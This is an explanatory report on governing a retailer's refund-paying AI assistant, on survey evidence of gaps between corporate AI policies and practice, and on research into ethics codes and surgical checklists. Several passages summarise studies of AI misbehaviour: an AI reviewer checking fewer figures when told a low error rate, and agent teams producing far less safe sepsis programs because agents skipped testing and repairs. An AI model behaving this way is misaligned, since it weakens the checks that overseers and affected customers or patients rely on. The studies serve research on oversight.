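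Reading a transcript differs from scanning an X-ray, so this effect may not be the same size here. If it occurs at all, a better assistant will help less than the retailer expects. Halving the errors to 500 would leave 150 uncorrected if 70% were still caught, but 250 if only 50% were.

The evidence that workload causes automation bias is mixed, so hiring more reviewers may not help. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, researchers have mostly linked the bias to doing several tasks at once, but they have also found it in people with a single task. Findings on time pressure conflict. Difficulty in verifying the machine's output may be a separate factor, which suggests putting the order, the dates and the relevant policy clause next to each decision.

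*Trusting the Tool* summarises research on two other remedies. Having the AI explain its answers can make people rely on it more, but it helps when checking an answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The retailer could do this for large refunds, where the extra minutes are worth it.

A second AI model could also do the reviewing, but it can have a similar weakness. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that another model had written, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt understated it by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one model and is not direct evidence about people. Still, it is a reason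 to keep a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure out of a reviewer's instructions, human or AI.

### How many tests would justify less review?

The retailer would like to improve the assistant until staff no longer have to read every conversation. It would then need evidence that the assistant alone gets fewer than 1% of conversations wrong.

Suppose the new version passes all 299 tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The retailer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. By a rule of thumb that Lijo also uses, the number of clean tests needed is about 3 divided by the target rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Checking 3,000 test conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours, far less than 1,700 hours every month.

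With one failure, the retailer would need 473 tests, rather than 299, to support the same 1% claim. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of 299 tests. After fixing whatever failed, the retailer needs fresh tests, because passing the same 299 would show that the engineers had fixed those cases, but little about the next 50,000 conversations.

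The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and both assumptions often fail. Testers tend to write a few dozen situations and reword each one several times. If 300 tests consist of 30 situations worded ten ways, and the assistant gets all ten versions of a situation right or all ten wrong, the retailer effectively has 30 tests, and passing all of them only supports a failure rate below about 10%.

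To be representative, tests need to resemble real customer conversations. The employees who write tests know the policy, spell product names correctly and ask one thing at a time, whereas customers send blurry photographs, combine three orders in one message and write in languages that nobody tested. The mix of requests also changes, as when many customers return unwanted presents in January. After a supplier updates the underlying model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

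Drawing the tests at random from recent real conversations solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help against fraud. Fraudsters look for the rare request that works, then use it repeatedly and share it, so a weakness that affects one ordinary conversation in 10,000 could affect most of theirs.

If the people marking the tests spot only 70% of the assistant's errors, 299 apparent passes support the claim that its failure rate is below about 1.4%, not below 1%.

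### Limits on an assistant that can pay

This assistant, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, can move money before anyone has read the conversation. The retailer can't be sure of the error rate, so it should also limit the damage an error can cause.

The control starts with permissions. The assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders. It can send money only to the card that paid for the order, and it can't change card details, prices or the refund rules. The payment system enforces these limits, so they hold even if a customer gets the assistant to attempt something else.

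The spending limits work the same way. Say the assistant normally refunds about £4,000 a day. With a daily limit of £5,000, a fraud that staff notice within a day costs at most £5,000, whether the assistant's error rate is 2% or 20%. The limit per order stops a single large mistake but not many small ones, so the daily limit is needed too. On the busiest days, some honest customers will have to wait for a member of staff.

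However, spending limits mainly protect the retailer, and the principle was about customers. An assistant could refuse every refund and still stay within its limit. The retailer could therefore let the assistant approve small refunds by itself but send every refusal to a person.

Reversibility follows a similar pattern. If the payment system holds each refund for a day, staff can cancel a wrong one. They could reverse a wrong refusal just as easily if they knew about it, but many customers will give up without complaining, so the retailer may not find out which refusals to reverse. A wrong statement is also hard to take back once the customer has acted on it.

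To reverse anything the assistant has done, staff need a log that it can't edit. For each conversation, the log should contain the messages, the order data the assistant saw, the model and policy versions, each action the assistant attempted, and whether the payment system allowed that action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that safeguards like these are common. It examined almost a million actions taken by agents running on the company's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and a model made the classifications, often with little information about the customer's wider system. The classifications also can't show whether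 the safeguards worked.

Anthropic also found that people require approval less often as they gain experience. New users of its coding agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they actively monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That may be right for a programmer watching one agent, but a supervisor at the retailer would have more than 1,600 conversations a day to watch and would have to rely mostly on the alarms and limits.

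### Design and operation

The retailer now has a decent set of controls on paper, but no evidence yet that they work in practice. A well-designed control can still fail for ordinary reasons. Somebody might raise the daily limit to £50,000 for a November sale and forget to lower it. The refund policy might change from 30 days to 60 without anyone updating the program that checks it. The off switch may work, but the weekend manager may not have the password for it.

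The retailer can find the first two by comparing the live settings with the approved ones every week, and the third by having the weekend manager use the switch. Testing whether reviewers read carefully is harder, because errors are too rare for the records to show who does.

Airports address this problem by inserting fake images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is mandatory in many countries. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a fake. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

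The retailer could plant 50 transcripts with known errors among the real ones each month, keeping them away from customers and the payment system. If reviewers catch 35, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 50% that the retailer's target requires.

Planted errors may also improve the reviewers' work, though the case for using them this way is weaker than the case for using them to measure it. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of the images. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 images with known targets and told them the answers afterwards. In later experiments, the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones, so the retailer should plant misapplied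 rules and not just wrong amounts. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

Testing the assistant itself can also reveal problems that its documents omit. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt an emotion-recognition system from an art installation and assessed it against a German research institute's catalogue of criteria. Their technical tests exposed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation and test procedures. They checked their own system on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, but could then fix the problems they found.

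All of this should leave a record of the requirement, the controls, the test results, the errors found and what staff did about them. For a more dangerous system, these records would form part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. People keep records better when they use them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed a small start-up as it turned 14 requirements of the EU's AI Act into tasks for its engineers. The engineers were keen on logging because it let them trace errors that customers reported, but they considered the benefits of formal technical documentation "negligible" beyond compliance. The evidence is limited, since Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer and only eight employees took part. Still, the retailer could build its record from the log that its staff already use to resolve complaints.

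Finally, the retailer decides in advance what will prompt a review of the whole arrangement. A new model version, a change in the refund policy or a new power for the assistant should each trigger a review before it goes live. A review should also follow a month with more than 1% uncorrected errors, a catch rate below half on the planted transcripts, or a refund sent to the wrong person. If none of these happens, a review every six months would catch slower changes.

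### Who can switch it off?

The retailer puts its head of customer service in charge of these controls. She can switch the assistant off without asking anyone, and a named deputy can do so when she is away. If the company expected her to get the sales director's approval first, she might not be able to switch it off on a busy Saturday. Her bonus shouldn't depend on how many conversations the assistant handles.

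Naming one owner may matter even when everyone involved wants the assistant to work well, because recent experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that good intentions can be insufficient. The experiments are relevant to the retailer if it divides the work between several agents, with one reading messages, another applying the policy and a third making payments. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found on 12 tasks that such teams could behave less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later investigated why, and what would help.

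In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but doing both was impossible. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

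The agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the whole program on patient data, so they often didn't discover that it was missing cases. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so they can't be sure how much of the gap the behaviours caused.

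Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. Across five models, the share of cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Adding a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, increased the gain to 32 points. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with only some models.

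The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and the lead and document together added 8.5. All the models were Anthropic's, and two of the four researchers work there. The retailer gave its head of customer service the same combination that worked in these tests, knowledge of the whole system and the authority to change it, though the tests are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a human owner.

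The two goals conflicted by design, so programs that caught more sepsis cases also treated more patients and cost more. A safety lead among the retailer's agents would probably wrongly refuse fewer customers but pay more refunds that weren't owed. The head of customer service has to decide how much overpayment the retailer will accept and write that figure next to the 1%.

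## How large is the gap between what companies publish and what they do?

The retailer's website promises that its AI treats every customer fairly. It doesn't mention the planted transcripts, the manager who can switch the assistant off, or the daily refund limit, which would mostly help fraudsters if published. A researcher who read only the website couldn't tell this retailer from one that made the same promise and did nothing else.

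Researchers have mostly measured the gap by counting what companies publish or by asking executives what their companies do. Both methods suggest that policies are much more common than working controls. In one group of large US companies, executives at nearly half say their company has bypassed its own AI governance at least once. But none of these studies tested the companies' controls, so they can't show how often the controls fail.

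### What companies publish

The largest count is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It found that 43.7% publish an AI strategy or guidelines, but 76% of those show no evidence of a policy for evaluating the quality of AI training data. About one company in ten therefore shows evidence of both.

| What the company reports publicly | Share of 2,972 companies |
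|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

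Fewer companies report measures that are closer to daily work. Two in five companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but fewer than one in 30 report a register of the models it would oversee.

The researchers included more companies from sectors where they thought AI posed greater risks to workers, and mostly chose the largest companies in each. They also balanced the list between developed and emerging markets and added some companies nominated by investors. A random sample of businesses would probably look worse, since 60% of the companies worth at least $50 billion had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion.

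The researchers then used a language model to fill in a survey form for each company from its annual reports, privacy policies and similar documents. They told it to record a practice only where a document clearly stated it, and they coded unclear cases as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, but the published method gives no error rate. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the researchers thank only 14 for sharing their practices, so the figures presumably come almost entirely from public documents.

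This is a sensible way to count disclosures, and it avoids giving companies credit for vague statements. It can't distinguish a company with no policy from one that keeps its policy private, so the true share without a training-data policy could be well below 76%. The share could also be higher if some companies claim policies they don't have. Companies that buy finished models may also have little to put in such a policy.

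This distinction is easy to lose when summarising the results. According to the report, 72% of companies do not *report* conducting any AI impact assessment. Fowler (2026), the Foundation's director of responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% do not conduct one, but acknowledges elsewhere in the article that companies may have policies they don't publish.

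An earlier round of the project covered 1,000 companies and came closer to measuring daily practice. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that 76% of the companies with an AI strategy had management oversight, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. The 41% may partly reflect which companies mentioned telling their staff, since any employee can read a policy on the company's website.

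The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found a similar pattern among 200 large technology companies. Of these, 77 had public AI principles and 24 explained their internal AI governance, so at least 53 published principles without explaining how they put them into practice. None of the 200 showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024.

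Disclosure counts are most useful for measuring what outsiders can check. Those 53 companies may have excellent processes behind their promises, but investors and customers have no description of those processes.

### What executives report

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) announced in September 2026 that companies' AI controls were not keeping pace with deployment. It had surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a summary by an adviser on AI governance, gives the main results:

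- 98% had a formal AI governance policy.
- 47% said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline.
- 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects.
- 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, also reports the 47% figure.

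At least 45% of the companies have a policy and have also bypassed their governance (98 + 47 − 100), if both percentages refer to all 202 respondents. This is probably the most direct evidence of the gap in any of these surveys, and executives have little reason to exaggerate it. But a company that skipped one review in a hundred launches would count the same as one that skipped all of them. Executives could also report only the cases they knew about. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The survey mentions deadlines as a motive, but interviews with staff are better for explaining the causes.

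Only 60% of the largest companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data published an AI strategy, while 98% of EY's respondents said they had a policy, even though their companies could be much smaller. A strategy is not quite the same as a policy, and the EY survey is more recent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many companies have policies they don't publish.

An earlier EY poll (2026) suggests that many AI projects never reach the approval process. The 500 respondents, all directors or above at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. This figure must be partly a guess, because executives may not know about projects that nobody asked them to approve.

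Official guidance rarely gives anyone the power to stop a project. In the same poll, half of the leaders said their head of AI governance or ethics could halt an important project on their own authority if it failed safety or ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to approve the halt or intervene. At those companies, someone who wants to stop a launch has to persuade a board or chief executive who may have promised it to investors.

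Managers may also underestimate what their staff do. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Of these, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it, and 31% reported unapproved tools in use (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But in a Deloitte survey of employees, a third admitted to using unapproved generative AI at work (Prickett, 2026, *Deloitte survey exposes compliance gaps*).

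If a third of employees use unapproved tools, and they are spread evenly across teams, about 98% of ten-person teams include at least one of them (1 − (2/3)^10). Far more than 31% of managers should then have such tools in their teams. The surveys covered different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that managers miss most of this use.

### A test of what executives know

EY has also tested executives' knowledge of AI controls. Its survey, published in autumn 2025, asked 975 top executives in 21 countries to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks (EY, 2025). All of them had some responsibility for AI and worked at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. On average, only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers scored 11%, which is effectively the same, since there were probably only about a hundred of them.

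It's hard to know how bad a score of 12% is, because EY's announcement doesn't give the questions. If each question had five options and one right answer, guessing would give 20%, so 12% would suggest a problem with the question or the answer key. If executives had to pick exactly the right two controls from a list of six, guessing would give about 7%. An executive who doesn't know the answers can also run a well-controlled company by employing people who do.

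The result weakens the evidence from the other surveys, though. The same executives said their organisations had already implemented an average of seven of EY's ten responsible-AI measures, but people who can't match controls to risks may not be good judges of whether those measures work.

The wording of the question probably also matters a lot. The first wave of the same series, published in June 2025, reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models (EY, 2025). Companies are unlikely to have improved from that to the seven measures out of ten reported a few months later. A consultant could cite the first figure to show that companies are unprepared, and a company could cite the second to show that it is in line with its peers.

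### Audits and assurance reviews

The advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in early 2026. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% lacked strong confidence that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Recamara, in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, describes the respondents as US leaders.

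The 78% figure reflects executives' confidence about passing an audit, not the results of actual audits, and an executive who was fairly confident would apparently still count towards it. The survey drew 100 people from each of nine industries and 50 from banking, so private equity had the same weight as manufacturing. Answers also varied by job, with technology chiefs five times as likely as operations chiefs to say that the workforce was fully ready for AI.

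Another Grant Thornton result is more useful because it depends less on judgement. Only 20% of organisations had a tested plan for responding to AI incidents, but nearly three-quarters were giving AI agents access to their data and processes, so more than half must have been doing so without a tested plan. An executive could be wrong about this too, but it is easier to establish whether a company has tested a plan than whether it would pass an unspecified audit.

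Gaetano's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. The true share of companies with such errors is probably higher, since those that didn't look would have found none. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) reports that top executives were more confident about AI's accuracy than practitioners were.

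The most encouraging finding comes from EY's September survey. Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Nearly all of these companies already had policies, which evidently didn't prevent the problems. The 92% is partly a sign that the reviews work, since they are meant to find problems before launch. Companies that bypass governance to meet a deadline may be skipping the step that would have caught such problems.

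Neely's summary doesn't make entirely clear what the 92% counts. If it is the share of organisations whose reviews had ever found a problem, the rate per review could be much lower. For example, if each organisation had carried out ten reviews, each with a 22% chance of finding a problem, about 92% of organisations would have found at least one (1 − 0.78^10). The figure also doesn't show how serious the problems were, or whether the reviewed systems caused less harm afterwards.

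EY has a commercial interest in this result because it sells assurance. EY's *Know Your AI* advertises a service for strengthening AI accountability through evidence, controls and human oversight. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), EY's article on the survey, was co-written by someone who helps lead AI work in its assurance practice. Grant Thornton also sells advice to companies worried about their governance. The Thomson Reuters Foundation offers its survey to companies free, but the project exists to encourage disclosure, and low counts help make that case. These interests don't make the figures false, but they probably influence which questions the sponsors ask and which answers they put in the headline.

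All of this evidence is weak by auditors' standards. The PCAOB treats asking staff as the weakest way to test a control, and most of these surveys relied only on staff's answers. The disclosure counts are based on documents, but only those that companies chose to publish. A better study would take a random sample of recent AI launches from many companies, check which ones went through the required review, and repeat some of the reviews. Companies would have to give the researchers access, and those with the worst records would be the least likely to agree.

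### Does better governance improve business results?

EY reported in October 2025 that survey respondents whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Monitoring plausibly helps, since a company that catches errors early has less to repair. EY describes the relationship as a correlation, but its headline says that companies advancing AI governance are "linked to better business outcomes", which many readers will take as a reason to invest in governance.

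A correlation this large can easily arise even if monitoring has no effect. Suppose half of companies use AI heavily and half are beginners. Among the heavy users, 80% monitor their AI and 70% report revenue growth. Among the beginners, 20% monitor it and 30% report growth. Within each group, monitoring makes no difference to growth. But overall, 62% of the companies that monitor would report growth, compared with 38% of those that don't, which makes them 63% more likely to report it.

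Grant Thornton's results suggest that real companies differ in this way. Among those with fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing an audit and 58% reported revenue growth from AI, compared with 7% and 15% of those still piloting it. Grant Thornton concludes that governance delivers performance, and describes the groups as the same organisations at different stages. But it surveyed them only once, over less than four weeks, so it didn't observe any company moving from one stage to the next. Companies still running pilots have also had little chance to earn revenue from AI, however good their governance is.

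Causation could also run the other way, because companies that already profit from AI can afford more monitoring. The same executive answered the questions about controls and about results, and an optimistic one might report both as good. EY also asked about ten measures and reported on at least five kinds of benefit, which makes at least 50 comparisons possible, and its announcement gives figures for two.

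A company with many branches could run a much better test by introducing monitoring in a randomly chosen half of them and, a year later, comparing errors, costs and revenue between the two groups.

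## Do codes of ethics and checklists change what people do?

Surveys of company practice can't easily show whether a policy changed what people do or whether the companies that adopt it were already different. Researchers have run better tests, mostly outside AI, of two cheap and common measures: codes of ethics, which describe how people should behave in general, and checklists, which name steps to take at a particular moment. The results for codes are mixed, and a code on its own seems to do little. Deaths fell by almost half in the best-known study of a surgical checklist but hardly at all in a much larger one, and observers have repeatedly found hospital staff ticking boxes for steps that nobody performed.

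### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two large associations with a code for software engineers, says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

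Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and were given a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The other half read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards.

Everyone then considered 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most came from questions programmers had posted online about issues such as collecting users' data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. The rest came from an earlier experiment on business students, which had also found no significant effect. Two scenarios resembled famous scandals. In one, the developer could take code home on a personal hard drive, as an engineer had done at the self-driving car company Waymo. In the other, the developer could write software to evade a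 test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among either students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues also tracked the students' visits to the page with the code, and the result was the same when they excluded two who had apparently not read it.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter. Nineteen students mentioned it afterwards, and none had agreed to write the test-evading software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had agreed. So had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned the scandal. Among the professionals, 43% of those who saw the code of ethics agreed to write the software, compared with 38% of those who didn't see it.

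McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from stories of real consequences than from a code of ethics. That's reasonable, but they didn't randomly assign which students knew about the scandal. Students who follow technology news may differ from other students in many ways, and anyone who recognised the scandal also knew which answer would look bad.

### How much the null result shows

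The experiment compared 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who didn't, which is too few people to rule out a modest effect. When a question splits people evenly, the margin of error on the difference between groups of that size is about 19 percentage points either way. If the code had changed the decision of one developer in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it.

In one of the intellectual property scenarios, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of the others. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40 on a single test, but about a quarter of the time at least once across 11 independent tests. The researchers rightly corrected for this to avoid false alarms, so the gap didn't count as significant. But the results might have looked the same if the code had influenced decisions about intellectual property and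 nothing else.

The control group also read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a one-sentence appeal. It can't show that such appeals do nothing.

Finally, participants reported what they would do in a questionnaire, with no boss, deadline or bonus. Those pressures could easily make a code less effective at work than in the questionnaire. However, a code can also give an employee grounds for refusing an order, and an experiment like this would miss that benefit because nobody was giving the participants orders.

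Even so, the result should concern companies that rely mainly on circulating a document. Some require employees to confirm that they have read the AI policy, which is about as much exposure as McNamara and colleagues' participants had. If one reading had a large effect on decisions, it would probably have shown up in the experiment. More controlled experiments would help, but a review of 161 studies in the area counted only two.

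### Research on business codes

There is much more research on companies' general codes of conduct, which cover matters such as bribery and fraud. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

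This tally doesn't mean that codes work about a third of the time, because it counts a questionnaire with 17 responses the same as one with thousands, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The studies also measured different outcomes, from child labour to corporate reputation.

The research method seems to have influenced the results too. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of practice, and questionnaires generally gave more positive results than other methods. In one organisation's 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective data. The most elaborate of these compared 485 US manufacturers and found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on how often federal agencies took action against the companies. That comparison is flawed because a company that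 expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code.

In one of the more encouraging cases, damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25% in the six months after a new code. Kaptein, who co-wrote the study, was also a director at a KPMG business that had helped more than 40 companies develop codes. The timing doesn't prove that the code caused the fall, but vehicle damage, unlike survey answers, doesn't depend on how employees describe their own behavior.

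Kaptein and Schwartz's examples suggest that staff respond more to managers and penalties than to a code of ethics. In an exercise with students, codes had an effect only when they came with sanctions. In another study, participants imagined a boss asking them to sign a report with a falsely large profit and destroy the real figures. One group learned that the company's code guaranteed amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. Their decisions differed from the other group's by only 3%. The researchers concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the study showed only that the manager had more influence than the code.

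Both readings lead to similar advice. If an online retailer's code of ethics requires staff to treat customers fairly but the sales director tells them to keep refunds down, most staff will probably follow the sales director. The company could do more by changing the director's targets than by rewriting the code.

A code of ethics may even do harm if the company does nothing else to support it. A 1994 study in the review found that employees had a worse view of ethics in their workplace when their company had only a code, and a better one when it also had ethics training and an ethics office. Employees may see a code on its own as being for show, or as a way for management to shift blame to them if somebody breaks the law.

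In *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), the existence of a code explained very little of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. The model explained 32% once it also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. These are still correlations. Managers who promote a code may also hire more carefully and set more realistic targets, and either could reduce misconduct on its own.

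Kaptein and Schwartz call it "rather simplistic" to test people immediately after they read a code, since codes are supposed to work through years of training, discussion and enforcement. That is a fair reason not to treat the ACM experiment as conclusive, but it is a weak defence for a company that has published a code and done nothing else.

Studies of AI guidelines have found similar results, though most rely on what people say about their work. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) cites earlier studies in which guidelines had limited influence on how developers worked. It also cites interviews in which developers without formal support relied on informal advice from colleagues.

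In 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology about how their organisations help staff use generative AI responsibly. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that many described too little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI's output. For some, adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly, and some recognised that they had no clear way to verify how their staff used it.

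The interviews identified three tensions: between enabling staff and controlling them, between approving a technology and holding people accountable for its use, and between efficiency and culture. The second is the most useful for a company writing an AI code. An employee can see from a list of approved tools that the chatbot is allowed, but still has to check the figures it produces. Someone who treats approval of the tool as approval of its answers could follow the list and still send a customer wrong information. Interviews can't establish how common this is, and leaders who can't see what their staff do are a weak source of evidence on it.

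### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Following a checklist takes less judgement than following a code of ethics. The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

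*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Each hospital was in a different country, from Tanzania to the United States. The results were striking, and thousands of hospitals adopted checklists. Ontario's government then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, so Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues could study almost all of the province's surgical hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014).

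| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Introduction | A local leader at each hospital, training, and feedback on weak areas | Hospitals made their own arrangements, with no formal team training required |
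| Evidence of use | Six safety steps all done for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The fall in deaths could still be real, which would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death changed by between a 20% fall and a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit but not the near-halving in the earlier study.

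The difference may partly be because Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since 61% of their operations were day cases and about a fifth were eye operations. Wealth may also have contributed. In the 2009 study, deaths fell less in the four hospitals in high-income countries (0.9% to 0.6%, not significant) than in the other four (2.1% to 1.0%). But complications fell substantially in both groups, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

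The earlier study may also have overestimated the effect. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room. This is reassuring, but staff knew about the project even when no observer was there.

Results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist might work. At one hospital in a lower-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably accounts for much of this improvement, because it prompted a step that staff had often missed and that doctors already knew prevented infections. At a hospital in a high-income country, staff performed all six measured steps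 for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. This might be due to better teamwork, since the checklist also introduced briefings that the researchers couldn't measure, or to chance or the effect of being studied.

The third explanation is that Ontario's hospitals introduced the checklist without the work that accompanied it in the 2009 study. In that study, researchers showed each hospital where its practice was weak, local teams adapted the checklist to the way they worked, and three hospitals changed where patients received their antibiotics. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals did use some special programme or education. But according to Urbach and colleagues, most other studies that found a large benefit had combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists.

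The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, replied in an editorial that three months was probably too short for an effect to appear. This argument is less persuasive than his doubts about compliance, because Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week of use and generally finished within three to six months, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer periods.

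### Boxes ticked for steps nobody took

Researchers who watched operations, rather than reading the forms, found large differences between the two:

| Study | What the records showed | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Five UK hospitals, 2013 | High compliance in hospital audits | Teams attempted the last stage of the checklist in 8.8% of operations |
| One hospital, 2021 | 100% compliance | 3.5% compliance |
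| One hospital, 2026 | 95.5% of items completed before the first cut | 46.8% completed |

The UK study, *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), covered 294 operations. Teams did better before the first cut, attempting the checks in 87.4% of operations, but they communicated all the required information in only 141 operations (48%). The share of operations in which teams attempted these checks ranged from 42% to 100% across hospitals. It did not differ significantly by type of surgery, which suggests that the variation between hospitals came from how each one was run.

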